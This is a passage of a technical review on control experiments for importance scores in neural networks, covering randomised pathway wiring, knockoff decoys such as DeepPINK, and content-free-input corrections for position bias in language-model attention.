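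The three significant differences are less certain than they appear because an ordinary test treats the 20 splits as independent, although they reuse the same patients. *Pathway-Masked Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks Yield an Interpretable Transcriptomic Score* uses a correction that increases the variance estimate based on the ratio of test to training size. This raised the p-value for its model's advantage over a simpler one from 0.003 to 0.060. For 20 splits of 80 to 20, the correction increases the variance of the average difference sixfold, from 1/20 of the split-to-split variance to 1/20 + 1/4. The effect of random wiring on MPVNN also varied widely between cancers, which the average doesn't show. It raised the C-index from 0.651 to 0.746 for colorectal cancer but lowered it from 0.710 to 0.598 for liver cancer.

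The same uncertainty limits what the 12 ties can establish, since an advantage of one or two hundredths could go unnoticed. But a large benefit from the real pathways would have shown up in at least one comparison, and none showed such a benefit.

Caranzano and colleagues also trained random networks at sparsity levels from 60% to 99%. The level set by the biological pathways was never better than the best random level, and it was significantly worse for DeepKEGG and for BINN, a model that classifies patients from protein measurements. The comparison somewhat favours the random networks because the researchers picked the best level after seeing the test results.

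### Two explanations for similar scores

The randomised models also gave similar importance scores. For PINNet, genes with a known link to Alzheimer's disease scored higher than other genes whether the pathways were real or random. Of the 100 highest-scoring features in DeepKEGG, 21 had a known link to tumours when the pathways were real and 20 when they were random. The rank correlation between the real and randomised models' feature scores was 0.4 for PASNet and 0.56 for BINN. Caranzano and colleagues conclude that pathway information gives no clear advantage in interpretability.

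If the original and randomised networks give similar importance scores, one explanation is that the data determine the scores. If a gene's activity tracks the disease closely, a network will rely on it whichever pathway node it is connected to. The other explanation is that the randomisation left some of the original structure in place, so both networks have the same bias.

The second explanation is weak for gene hubs in PASNet. The randomisation preserves the number of genes in each pathway but not the number of pathways per gene. PASNet's genes belong to 6.5 pathways on average. Assigning genes to pathways at random puts nearly every gene in between one and 14 pathways, with a standard deviation of about 2.5, so the most connected genes lose most of their extra connections. If gene hubs had dominated the original scores, randomising the wiring should have lowered the correlation.

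Rewiring leaves the labels unchanged, but it also leaves unchanged how much each gene varies between patients. High variance can raise a gene's score even when the gene has nothing to do with the disease. Training both networks on shuffled labels would help test for this. If their scores still correlated at 0.4, the labels couldn't be the reason.

The correlations are also hard to interpret without knowing how well two replicates with the same wiring agree. If PASNet's same-wiring replicates also correlate at 0.4, rewiring changed nothing, but if they correlate at 0.95, it changed a great deal. PASNet's AUC of 0.600 is not far above chance, which suggests that its scores are noisy even without rewiring.

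DeepKEGG's counts of 21 and 20 known tumour genes could both be due to chance. If a fifth of all its features were on the list of known tumour genes, 100 features picked at random would include about 20 of them. The counts also don't show which genes each model found, so the two sets could have no gene in common.

*Pathway-Masked Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks Yield an Interpretable Transcriptomic Score* points out that lists of known genes can also mislead because catalogued cancer genes tend to be well studied and therefore heavily connected. Any ranking that favours hubs will find many of them, even if the network has learned nothing. The researchers therefore compared their top genes with thousands of random gene sets that had the same mix of connectivity, as well as with all genes.

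Fortelny and Bock encountered this problem with their network for T cell receptor signalling. They shuffled its connections by swapping them, so every node kept the same number of incoming and outgoing connections. Each swap had to create two connections absent from the original network, and a random ordering of the nodes prevented loops. They then trained the shuffled networks and checked whether known regulators of T cell signalling were concentrated among the high-scoring nodes.

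Before any correction for connectivity, the shuffled networks were about as good as the real one at giving known regulators high scores, even when trained on artificial control inputs instead of T cell data. The data can't explain this result, so it must come from the structure that survived shuffling. Known regulators probably have many connections, and the swaps preserve the number of connections each protein has.

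Fortelny and Bock corrected the scores for connectivity by comparing them with control scores. After this correction, the real network was among those with the strongest concentration of known regulators, and the few shuffled networks that matched it were notably similar to it. This is better evidence that the real connections help interpretation, although it would be stronger if the real network had beaten all the shuffled ones.

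### Why the accuracy results differ

Fortelny and Bock's shuffled T cell networks generally predicted worse than the real one, whereas the 15 models that Caranzano and colleagues tested with randomised pathways predicted about as well as the originals. More thorough shuffling can't explain why Fortelny and Bock found a difference, because their method preserves more of the original network, which should have made a difference harder to find.

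Measurement noise is a more likely reason. Half of the real T cell network's replicates had an AUC between 0.979 and 0.987, so a loss of 0.01 would be visible. The standard deviation of AUC between splits was 0.021 for P-NET and 0.067 for PASNet, both larger than that loss.

The training settings may also have contributed. Fortelny and Bock chose the learning rate, weight penalty and dropout for the real network and reused them for the shuffled networks, where they may have worked less well. Caranzano and colleagues also used settings chosen for the real pathways, but their randomised models still matched the originals.

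The wiring also differs. Fortelny and Bock traced known signalling paths from the receptor whose stimulation their T cell network had to predict. P-NET's wiring comes from Reactome, which covers processes throughout the cell, many of which may have little to do with metastasis. In addition, most hidden nodes in the T cell network could receive information from only a small fraction of the genes, so losing one useful connection may harm performance more.

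*Heterogeneous Connectivity in Sparse Networks* (2026) supports that last point. The researchers varied how evenly connections were spread over the nodes, from all going to a few hubs to every node receiving the same number, and found no measurable effect on accuracy. They expect the choice of connections to matter more when a network has little capacity to spare for its task. Nobody has tested these explanations by applying both randomisations to the same model and dataset.

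Results for a more recent model are mixed. *HINN prioritizes multi-omics biomarkers associated with cognitive decline* presents a network that predicts scores on four cognitive tests from several kinds of molecular data. Shuffling its connections at the same sparsity increased the mean squared error, most clearly for two of the tests. But by mean absolute error, some of the altered networks did slightly better than the original on three of the four tests. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so the original wiring may prevent a few bad predictions without improving the typical one.

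### Networks wired like a fly's brain

Two groups have randomised the wiring of fruit fly connectomes, maps of the connections between neurons in a brain, and reached different conclusions.

In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) trained a model of the fly's visual system, with 45,669 nodes and about 1.5 million connections, to recognise the direction of a moving edge. The table gives the randomised network's value minus the real network's after five training steps, so a positive difference in error favours the real wiring.

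| Starting weights | Randomised wiring | Difference in error | Difference in activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previously trained on the real wiring | Same number of connections | 0.184 | 1.206 |
| Random, shared by both networks | Same number of connections | −0.002 | 0.032 |
| Random, shared by both networks | Same connections per node | 0.0003 | −0.011 |

In the first comparison, both networks started from weights already trained on the real wiring, which put the randomised network at a disadvantage. The real wiring seemed to learn much faster and to need less activity. When both networks started from the same random weights, the difference in error vanished, as did nearly all of the difference in activity. Preserving each node's connections removed the rest. A control for importance scores needs the same precaution, because weights copied from the original network retain the effects of its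 training.

Dhiman's strictest control is weaker than it sounds because it leaves most of the real network's connections unchanged. The network has 1.5 million connections, and the control uses 250,000 swaps, each of which changes two connections. If the program picks connections at random, about 72% of them are never swapped.

Training also lasted only five or ten steps. The six directions are evenly spaced points on a circle, so a network that always output zero would have a mean squared error of 0.5 per coordinate. With random starting weights, both networks had an error of about 0.52. If Dhiman averaged the error over the two coordinates, as is usual, neither network had learned the task, and the wiring had had little chance to affect the error.

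*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the whole brain's connectome to control a simulated fly's body. The network first imitated an existing controller and then improved by trial and error. The real wiring still outperformed randomised wiring. In the hardest condition, walking fast while turning sharply, its average orientation error was 8.29 degrees, compared with 13.55 for a randomised network with the same number of connections per neuron and 125.36 for a fully random one.

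That comparison changes both the wiring and the connection strengths. The real network's connections had fixed strengths based on how many synapses join each pair of neurons and whether they excite or inhibit, while all connections in the randomised networks had the same strength. When Jin and colleagues gave the real network equal strengths as well, its error rose to 11.00 degrees. About half of its lead over the strict control therefore came from the strengths, and the other half is the better estimate of what the wiring contributes. In the easiest condition, the strengths made almost no difference, and the real wiring led by 4.91 to 7.84.

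The two results are compatible, because the tasks differ and Jin and colleagues trained their networks fully. Neither study compared importance scores, but Jin and colleagues found that sensory, central and motor neurons developed distinct activity patterns in the real network and not in a fully random one. Since that random network also lacked the real one's hubs, the patterns might come from how many connections each neuron has rather than which neurons it connects to.

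### Pathway names after rewiring

Input features keep their meaning when the wiring changes, so a gene's scores in the original and rewired networks are comparable. A hidden node's meaning depends on its connections, so rewiring removes it. PASNet's pathways contain an average of 49 of the 4,359 genes. After Caranzano and colleagues' randomisation, the inputs to a node labelled with a pathway of that size share, on average, about half a gene with that pathway. A high score for the cell-cycle control node in the rewired network is therefore not evidence about cell-cycle control.

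Caranzano and colleagues left one model, PathCNN, out of their comparison of importance scores because it scores whole pathways, and its randomised "pathways" no longer correspond to anything in biology. Fortelny and Bock did compare hidden nodes by name and found a weak positive correlation between the real and shuffled networks. Because a shuffled node has different neighbours, their comparison is more between positions in the network than between proteins.

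A position's average score over many rewired networks is still useful, because it estimates the score a node with that many connections gets when its inputs are arbitrary. If a pathway scores well above this average, its size alone doesn't explain the score. A single rewired network can't provide a control score for a pathway, because each rewiring also changes every other node, and competition from those nodes affects the score.

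Adding false connections to the real ones avoids the problem, because the nodes keep most of their meaning. In *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026) added 100 random connections to a network that models signalling inside cells. If training distinguishes real interactions from false ones, the false ones should end up with smaller weights. To test this, they divided the average weight size of the false connections by that of the real ones, calculating each average as the area above the cumulative distribution curve of weight sizes. A ratio of 1 means that training did not distinguish between the two kinds.

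They used three datasets with three strengths of weight penalty, and trained 50 networks for each combination. The ratio was below 1 in seven of the nine combinations. Both exceptions came from the larger of the two experimental datasets at the weaker penalties, and one of those penalties gave the best predictions on that dataset. The penalty that gives the best predictions therefore does not always remove false connections. On artificial data with known true weights, networks with a lower ratio tended to have weights closer to the truth, but the correlation was only −0.379, so a low ratio is only weak evidence that any particular connection is real.

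## Decoy features inside the same network

A researcher gives every real feature a decoy, an artificial feature that resembles it but has no link of its own to the label, and trains one network on both. A real feature counts as important only if it scores higher than its decoy. A shuffled-label control needs a separate training run in which the real features lose their relation to the label, whereas decoys are trained alongside real features that keep it. The drawback is that the network has twice as many inputs.

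The comparison is fair only if an irrelevant feature and its decoy are equally likely to get the higher importance score. That depends on how the researcher makes the decoy and where it enters the network.

### Permuted copies and knockoffs

The easiest way to make decoys is to copy the data table and shuffle the copy's rows, so that each patient's label is paired with another patient's values. Each decoy keeps the distribution of the feature it was copied from, and the decoys keep their correlations with one another, but they lose their correlations with the real features.

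That loss can ruin the comparison, as Barber and Candès (2014) showed in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*. They simulated 300 observations of 100 features, with a correlation of 0.3 between any two features. The response was a multiple of the sum of the first 30 features plus noise, so the other 70 were irrelevant. They compared features with decoys using the Lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to zero. The target false discovery rate, which is the average share of irrelevant features among those selected, was 20%, but the rate with permuted copies as decoys was 45.61%.

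In this design, a relevant feature has a correlation of about 0.55 with the response. An irrelevant feature reaches about 0.51 because it correlates with all 30 relevant ones. A permuted copy correlates with none of the real features, and its correlation with the response stays near zero, so irrelevant features easily score higher than their decoys.

Knockoffs are decoys that keep these correlations, and with them the false discovery rate was 12.29%. *Panning for Gold* (2016) defines them for features $X$ of any distribution and a label $Y$. Knockoffs $\tilde X$ must satisfy

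$$(X, \tilde X)_{\text{swap}(S)} \overset{d}{=} (X, \tilde X) \ \text{ for every set } S, \qquad \tilde X \perp Y \mid X .$$

The condition on the left, exchangeability, means that swapping any set of real features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the features unchanged, so you can't tell from the feature values alone which member of a pair is real. The condition on the right means that the knockoffs add no information about the label once the real features are known. It holds if the researcher makes the knockoffs without looking at the labels.

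For normally distributed features, exchangeability is a matter of means and correlations. Take two features with a correlation of 0.6.

| Correlation of feature 1's decoy with | Permuted copy | Knockoff |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Feature 2's decoy | 0.6 | 0.6 |

We can choose only the correlation between a feature and its own knockoff. A lower value makes the two easier to tell apart, but 0.2 is the lowest that both features can have at once. If the features had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, the lowest value would be 0.8. Each knockoff would then be nearly a copy of its feature, and it would be hard for even a relevant feature to score higher than its knockoff.

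The scoring method must also ensure that swapping a feature with its knockoff swaps their two scores and leaves the others unchanged. *Panning for Gold* proves that, when all the conditions hold, an irrelevant feature is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it, whatever the size of the difference between their scores.

### How DeepPINK pairs each feature with its knockoff

Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018) brought knockoffs to neural networks in *DeepPINK*. They first fed features and knockoffs into an ordinary fully connected network, which often failed to find the relevant features. Their solution was an extra layer in front of it:

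1. Generate a knockoff $\tilde X_j$ for each feature $X_j$.
2. Connect each pair to a node of its own, called a filter, which outputs $z_j X_j + \tilde z_j \tilde X_j$. The weights $z_j$ and $\tilde z_j$ start out equal.
3. Feed the filters into a network with two hidden layers and train everything on the labels.
4. For each filter, multiply the weights along every path from it to the output and combine the products into one number, $w_j$. The feature's importance is $Z_j = z_j w_j$ and the knockoff's is $\tilde Z_j = \tilde z_j w_j$.
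5. Compute the difference of their squares:

$$W_j = Z_j^2 - \tilde Z_j^2 = w_j^2 \left( z_j^2 - \tilde z_j^2 \right).$$

The feature and its knockoff share every connection after the filter, so they share $w_j$. The sign of $W_j$ depends only on which of the two filter weights grew larger, and the architecture does not favor either one.

The last step is to choose a threshold. For a target false discovery rate $q$, the procedure finds the smallest $t$ for which

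$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

and selects the features with $W_j \ge t$. Suppose that $q = 0.2$, that ten features have $W_j$ at or above $t$, and that one has $W_j$ at or below $-t$. The ratio is $(1+1)/10 = 0.2$, so this $t$ passes, and if no smaller one does, the procedure selects the ten features. Irrelevant features fall on either side of zero with equal probability. One clear win for a knockoff therefore suggests about one irrelevant feature among the ten, and the added 1 makes the estimate more cautious. With nine features above $t$, the ratio would be 0.22 and the threshold would fail.

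Because of the added 1, the procedure at $q = 0.2$ must select at least five features or none, even if no knockoff wins. If a disease has only three relevant genes, they can be selected only alongside irrelevant ones, and the procedure will select nothing about three times in four, however strong the three are. Leaving out the 1 removes this minimum, but the guarantee then covers only a modified error rate. In one of Barber and Candès's simulations with strongly correlated features, the false discovery rate without the 1 reached 26.67% against a target of 20%.

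Lu and colleagues tested DeepPINK on simulated data with 1,000 observations. In the nonlinear version, ten features were relevant and the response followed the cube of their weighted sum. The target false discovery rate was 0.2. Power is the share of relevant features that a method found.

| Number of features | DeepPINK, error rate | DeepPINK, power | Ordinary network, error rate | Ordinary network, power | DeepLIFT, error rate | DeepLIFT, power |
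|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 3,000 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

Lu and colleagues attribute the difference in power to the pairing layer. One likely reason is that in an ordinary network, a feature and its knockoff start from different random weights, which makes every comparison between them vary more from seed to seed. They report that the ordinary network and DeepLIFT kept to the target error rate, but some of their figures exceed it, reaching 0.32 for DeepLIFT with 2,500 features. They ran only 20 repetitions per setting, so chance may explain the excess.

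The guarantee depends on the knockoffs being exchangeable with the real features. Lu and colleagues generated their knockoffs as if the features were normally distributed, using correlations estimated from the data. They also applied DeepPINK to HIV mutations, which are either present or absent. If they used the same method for these, the knockoffs took continuous values and were not exchangeable with the real features. The results were still plausible. For one drug, all 18 mutations that DeepPINK selected were on a list of mutations associated with treatment by drugs of that class.

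Newer work tries to improve both the knockoffs and the scores. In *DiffKnock*, Ge and Lu (2025) generate knockoffs with a diffusion model, which learns to produce realistic samples by removing noise step by step. In their simulations, at the same target error rate, this method found more relevant features than knockoffs from autoencoders, an older kind of generator. *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (2025) proposes a procedure whose guarantee holds in the limit of large datasets.

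Zou and Tian (2026) object that DeepPINK's scores depend on weights deep inside the network, whose size may be a poor guide to relevance, and on a single penalty setting. When features are strongly correlated, that setting can affect which of them the network selects. Their method, *GRIP2*, changes the strength and shape of the penalty every few dozen training steps. It then averages the size of each input's first-layer weights over all these settings, on the reasoning that a relevant feature will stay active under most of them. *SelectPFN* (2026) notes that flexible scores like DeepPINK's still have the practical drawback of requiring a new network to be trained for every dataset.

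### Decoys need the same connections as their partners

Zou and Tian's proof that swapping inputs swaps their scores relies on every input connecting to every node in the first layer, which means that swapping two inputs has the same effect as swapping their weights. In a sparse network, this is true only if the two inputs connect to the same nodes.

The two-node example shows what happens when a feature and its decoy are connected to different nodes. Suppose we add an irrelevant feature, made of pure noise, as an input to node B, the hub, and add its decoy, independent noise of the same size, as an input to node A. The best linear fit still gives B four times the outgoing weight of A, so the irrelevant feature always gets four times its decoy's coefficient. If the two trade places, the irrelevant feature always gets the smaller coefficient. Both results come from the wiring rather than the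 data, and the threshold no longer works because the signs of the irrelevant features no longer behave like coin flips.

DeepPINK's pairing layer avoids this problem, and it could go in front of a visible neural network. In P-NET, each of a gene's three inputs would share a filter with its decoy, and the connections from the gene node onwards would stay the same. Giving the decoys their own gene nodes with the same pathway connections would also be fair, but it would double the number of gene nodes feeding each pathway and so change the network under study.

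Pairing removes architectural bias from the sign of $W_j$ but not from its size. Suppose two genes both have filter weights of 0.6 for the real feature and 0.5 for the decoy. If one gene's path to the output is four times as strong because it feeds a hub, its $W_j$ is 16 times as large. That gene ranks far higher and is more likely to clear the threshold, despite the identical filter weights. $W_j$ is therefore suitable for selecting features at a given error rate, but ranking the selected genes by it reintroduces architectural bias.

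### Half a million genetic variants and their decoys

In *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, Reynolds and Pan (2025) used decoys to compare attribution methods. They trained networks to predict height, adjusted for age and sex, from more than half a million genetic variants in about 300,000 people. The networks were fully connected, so a decoy's position gave it no advantage.

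The decoys are permuted copies of the genotypes. The program loads the genotypes in chunks and shuffles the people within each chunk, using the same order for every variant in it. Each variant keeps its allele frequencies (how common each of its versions is), and neighbouring variants within a chunk, which people tend to inherit together, stay linked. The shuffling removes only the match between genotypes and heights.

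The benchmark measures three things:

- **Recall** is the share of 400 artificial variants, built to correlate with height, that a method ranks in its top 1%. A quarter of them are additive (each copy has an effect), a quarter dominant (one copy is enough), a quarter recessive (two copies are needed), and a quarter work only in pairs.
- **Precision** is 1 minus the ratio of decoys to real variants in the top 1%.
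- **Variability** is the standard deviation of a variant's score across ten replicate networks, divided by its mean. The table gives the median over variants.

| Method | Recall, additive | Recall, dominant | Recall, recessive | Recall, pairs | Precision | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
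| Gradient SHAP | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Gradient SHAP, smoothed | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| DeepLIFT, smoothed | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.43 |

Gradient SHAP averages gradients multiplied by the input's difference from a baseline. The smoothed versions use SmoothGrad. A standard linear test that examined one variant at a time found all the additive variants and 83% of the dominant ones, but none of the others.

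The choice of baseline probably explains why three of the methods missed so many dominant variants, and therefore part of the difference in recall. Reynolds and Pan used the most common genotype as the baseline, and only 10 to 14% of people carried a given dominant variant. Everyone else was at the baseline and contributed a score of zero, much like the black pixels in a picture of a digit. The plain gradient avoids these zeros because it doesn't multiply by the difference from the baseline, and SmoothGrad avoids them because its noise moves everyone off the baseline.

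Reynolds and Pan conclude that stability depends more on the attribution method than on the network's depth, but their numbers don't clearly support this. With two hidden layers instead of three, the gradient's variability fell from 0.38 to about 0.29 and that of integrated gradients from 0.46 to about 0.34, so removing a layer made more difference than changing the method. The recall and precision figures each come from a single trained network, so they don't show how much either would vary with the seed.

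The precision figures are probably too high as well. A precision of 0.92 for the gradient corresponds to about 10,800 real variants and 900 decoys in the top 1%. The calculation assumes that irrelevant real variants reach the top as often as decoys do. But an irrelevant variant next to one that affects height is correlated with that neighbor, while its permuted decoy is not. Barber and Candès demonstrated this flaw. Reynolds and Pan acknowledge that their decoys don't reproduce all the correlations, and they suggest DeepPINK as an alternative. Making knockoffs for half a million variants would take much more computation.

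### Which kind of irrelevance a decoy tests

Whether that neighbouring variant is a false discovery depends on what "irrelevant" means. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish several meanings. A feature is a functional null if changing it alone never changes the model's output. It is a conditional null if the label is independent of it given all the other features. It is a risk null if the best model of a given type predicts equally well without it.

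A feature can be a conditional null and a risk null without being a functional null. Suppose that $X_1 = X_2$ and that the model computes $\tfrac12 X_1 + \tfrac12 X_2$, which equals the label. Changing $X_1$ alone changes the output, so $X_1$ is not a functional null. But $X_1$ adds no information about the label once $X_2$ is known, so it is a conditional null. It is also a risk null, because a model using only $X_2$ can predict the label perfectly.

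Removing a feature can also raise prediction error even when the feature is independent of the label given the other features. Let $X_1$ be uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and let both $X_2$ and the label equal $X_1^2$. Then $X_2$ is a conditional null, since $X_1$ determines the label. But a linear model can't square $X_1$, so removing $X_2$ raises its mean squared error from 0 to 0.089. A model flexible enough to compute the square would still have zero error without $X_2$.

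Knockoffs test for conditional nulls. If two features are identical, a valid knockoff of either must also be identical to it, so $W_j$ is zero for both and the procedure selects neither, even though together they determine the label. Permuted copies provide a much weaker test. A permuted copy is a valid control only for a feature that is unrelated to both the label and all the other features, so a real feature can score higher than its copy merely by correlating with a relevant feature. In the case of the neighbouring variant, the higher score still points to the right region of the genome. *Panning for Gold* acknowledges that this is useful, but warns that an error rate counted in variants can then be misleading about the number of regions found.

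Neither kind of decoy tests for functional nulls. Training rarely sets a decoy's weights to exactly zero, so a real feature can score lower than its decoy and still affect the output. An engineer who wants to know which inputs a network uses shouldn't dismiss a feature just because it scores lower.

Raskutti and colleagues found the same disagreement in real data. They applied 12 importance methods to 461 tumours, using 300 molecular measurements to tell two types of cancer apart. Integrated gradients gave the protein beta-catenin high importance because the predicted probability changed abruptly with its level, while knockoffs gave no evidence that it added information to the other measurements. For one microRNA (a short RNA that regulates genes), knockoffs gave a high score although the predicted probability hardly changed with its level. A biologist looking for a measurement that adds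 new information would follow up the microRNA.

### Hidden nodes have no decoys

Decoys calibrate the scores of input features but provide no control score for hidden nodes. In DeepPINK, every node after the filters receives a mixture of real features and knockoffs, so no pathway node has a decoy counterpart.

A researcher could try to give each pathway node a twin connected to the decoys of that pathway's genes. But many genes belong to several pathways, so swapping one pathway's genes with their decoys would also change the inputs of every overlapping pathway. The swap then wouldn't simply exchange the scores of the node and its twin, so the coin-flip argument would fail and the guarantee would no longer hold.

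Raskutti and colleagues suggest extending their definitions to hidden units, but caution that such units may be redundant or not uniquely determined by the data. A pathway node could then be null by one definition and relevant by another, as one of two identical genes can be.

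## Content-free inputs and position effects in language models

Retraining a large language model on shuffled labels or with rewired connections would be too expensive, so researchers apply the control to the finished model. They feed it text without relevant content and record which parts of the input still score high. The scores often depend on position. Many models use facts at the beginning or end of a long input better than facts in the middle, a pattern researchers call "lost in the middle".

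### Three tokens and a causal mask

Nearly all of these models are transformers, which move information between tokens by attention. In each layer, every token gets a set of weights that sum to one, and the layer uses them to average the information held at other tokens. A causal mask limits each token to itself and the tokens before it, because the model has to predict the next token without seeing it.

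Before training, the attention weights are nearly equal. In a three-token text, the first token draws only on itself, the second averages the first two, and the third averages all three. The table shows how much each token contributes to the third after two such layers.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights of token 3 in each layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Contribution after two layers, attention only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
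| Contribution after two layers, with residual connections | 32% | 24% | 44% |

Token 1's share grows because it is part of every average. By the second layer, token 2 is already half token 1, so averaging over token 2 brings in more of token 1. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that with attention alone, and under mild limits on the weights, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added.

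Real transformers also have residual (skip) connections. The last row assumes that each layer keeps half of its input and takes the other half from attention. Token 3 then keeps much of its own information, and the middle token contributes least.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives the general formula and compares it with an untrained 24-layer network with the architecture of Qwen2, an open language model. Chowdhury used the size of the gradient to measure how strongly each of 2,048 input positions affected the final token. The profile was U-shaped and had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the formula. Removing the rotary encoding, which represents the distance between tokens, hardly changed the profile.

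A similar calculation predicts the profiles of trained models. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, studied five models that use ALiBi, a rule that lowers attention in proportion to distance. They set the part of each attention score that depends on the text to zero, leaving only the mask and the distance rule. Influence had to move by an average of 2 to 15% of the text's length to turn the predicted profile into the measured one. Without residual connections, the figure was 61 to 66%. But the prediction isn't purely architectural, because it uses measurements from the trained models of how much each layer takes from attention and how much it keeps.

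### Subtracting the attention to a dummy document

Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, turned the content-free control into a correction. They gave Vicuna, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They then recorded the average attention that each document received as the model began its reply. Documents at both ends received the most, even after the researchers shuffled them. Their model of the attention to document $x$ at position $k$ is

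$$\text{Attn}(x, k) = \text{rel}(x) + \text{bias}(k) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\text{rel}$ is the document's relevance, $\text{bias}$ is the effect of the position and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A dummy document has the same relevance wherever it stands. Subtracting its attention at position $k$ from that of the real document cancels the position term and leaves the real document's relevance minus a constant.

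The formula was tested on 100 questions. If the formula is right, a position that draws more attention than another to one document should do so for any document, and this held in 83% of comparisons. Likewise, a document that draws more attention than another at one position should do so at any position, which held in 72%. Chance would give about 50%.

Any formula that rises with both relevance and position would pass these two tests. If the two terms add, the gap in attention between two documents must also be the same at every position. The rank correlation between gaps at different positions was 0.76, which is decent support for adding. But a formula that multiplies relevance and position reached 0.75, so the data barely favour the additive one.

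The right correction is to subtract the dummy input's attention if the effects of position and content add, and to divide by it if they multiply.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the real document | 36% | 20% | 25% |
| Attention to a dummy document | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Difference | 6 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| Ratio | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

Raw attention ranks the middle document last. Both corrections rank it first but order the other two differently. Subtraction ranks the document at position 1 second, while division ranks it third.

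The correction helped find the right document. When that document was in the middle of 20, it ranked in the top three by raw attention only 20.5% of the time, little better than the 15% expected by chance. Ranking by the difference raised this to 68.3%.

Hsieh and colleagues then rescaled the attention weights in the upper half of the model's layers while it was answering, so that each document's share of attention followed its corrected score. The table gives two of their results with 20 documents, as the percentage of correct answers before and after rescaling. Tulu is another model with 7 billion parameters.

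| Model and question set | Answer in document 1 | Answer in document 10 | Answer in document 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, Natural Questions | 71.9 → 66.4 | 47.3 → 56.2 | 50.7 → 51.8 |
| Tulu, SynthWiki | 80.4 → 82.2 | 60.3 → 75.2 | 95.8 → 96.1 |

The correction raised accuracy in 22 of 24 settings, and by 5 to 15 points when the answer was in the middle. Both losses occurred with Vicuna when the answer was in the first document. A preference for the first document helps when the answer is there, and Hsieh and colleagues warn that such preferences may suit some tasks. Sorting the documents by raw attention, so that those most likely to contain the answer are where the model attends most, is simpler and sometimes worked better. On SynthWiki with 20 documents, Tulu averaged 94.2% with sorting and 84.5% with the correction, but sorting did worse on Natural Questions.

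### Re-ranking with an empty query

Search engines often fetch a rough list of documents and then re-rank it with a slower model. Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, do this with attention and an empty query:

1. Put all the documents in one prompt, followed by the query. For each document token, add up the attention it receives from the query's tokens over all layers, and divide by the number of query tokens.
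2. Repeat this with "N/A" in place of the query.
3. Subtract the second score from the first, token by token.
4. Drop tokens whose difference is abnormally low, and add up the rest for each document.

This method removes the question and keeps the documents, whereas Hsieh and colleagues replace the document. Its control score therefore also includes attention that parts of a document attract regardless of the question. In Llama 3.1, titles, names and punctuation attracted such attention. Subtracting the control score improved the ranking on all four datasets in the ablation. On questions about finance, a score that rewards ranking relevant documents near the top rose from 28.8 to 38.1 out of 100.

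The subtraction removes only part of the position effect. In *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking*, Karypis, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues (2026) reordered the documents and compared the scores, using three models and two datasets. Their correlations imply that 59 to 65% of document pairs kept their relative rank without the subtraction and 65 to 74% with it. The figure would be 100% for a method unaffected by position and 50% by chance.

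They also found that the control can remove the signal. Prompts now often include an instruction along with the query, such as a long description of the user and their needs. Replacing only the query with "N/A" leaves this description in the control, where it still directs attention to the relevant documents. With Gemma 3, the ranking score (from 0 to 1) was 0.578 without correction and fell to 0.275 with the standard correction. Removing the description from the control as well raised the score to 0.825.

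To confirm the cause, Karypis and colleagues ranked documents only by how much the description changed the control scores, with no query in the prompt. This ranking scored 0.62 to 0.78 across the three models, compared with about 0.05 for a control without the description, so the supposedly empty input contained most of the information the models needed.

Removing every instruction from the control can also fail. When all queries shared one short instruction, the control had to include it because it attracted attention without pointing to the relevant documents. On one such task, leaving the instruction out of the control reduced the Qwen3 model's score from 0.809 to 0.293. Whether an input is content-free therefore depends on the task, and researchers have to test it.

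### Attention as a measure of importance

All of these corrections treat attention as a measure of importance, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is disputed. In the three-token example, token 3 gives equal weight to all three tokens in both layers, but with residual connections their contributions are 32%, 24% and 44%. Attention weights also don't reflect the size of the value vectors they multiply, so a token with half of the attention contributes almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero.

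Hsieh and colleagues found that in 74% of the questions Vicuna got wrong when the answer was in the middle, the document whose wording most resembled the reply was in the half that received more attention. That is only a correlation, but when they changed the attention directly by rescaling it, the answers changed too. So attention does affect what these models write, although a document's share of attention may not equal its share of influence.

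### Architecture or pretraining text

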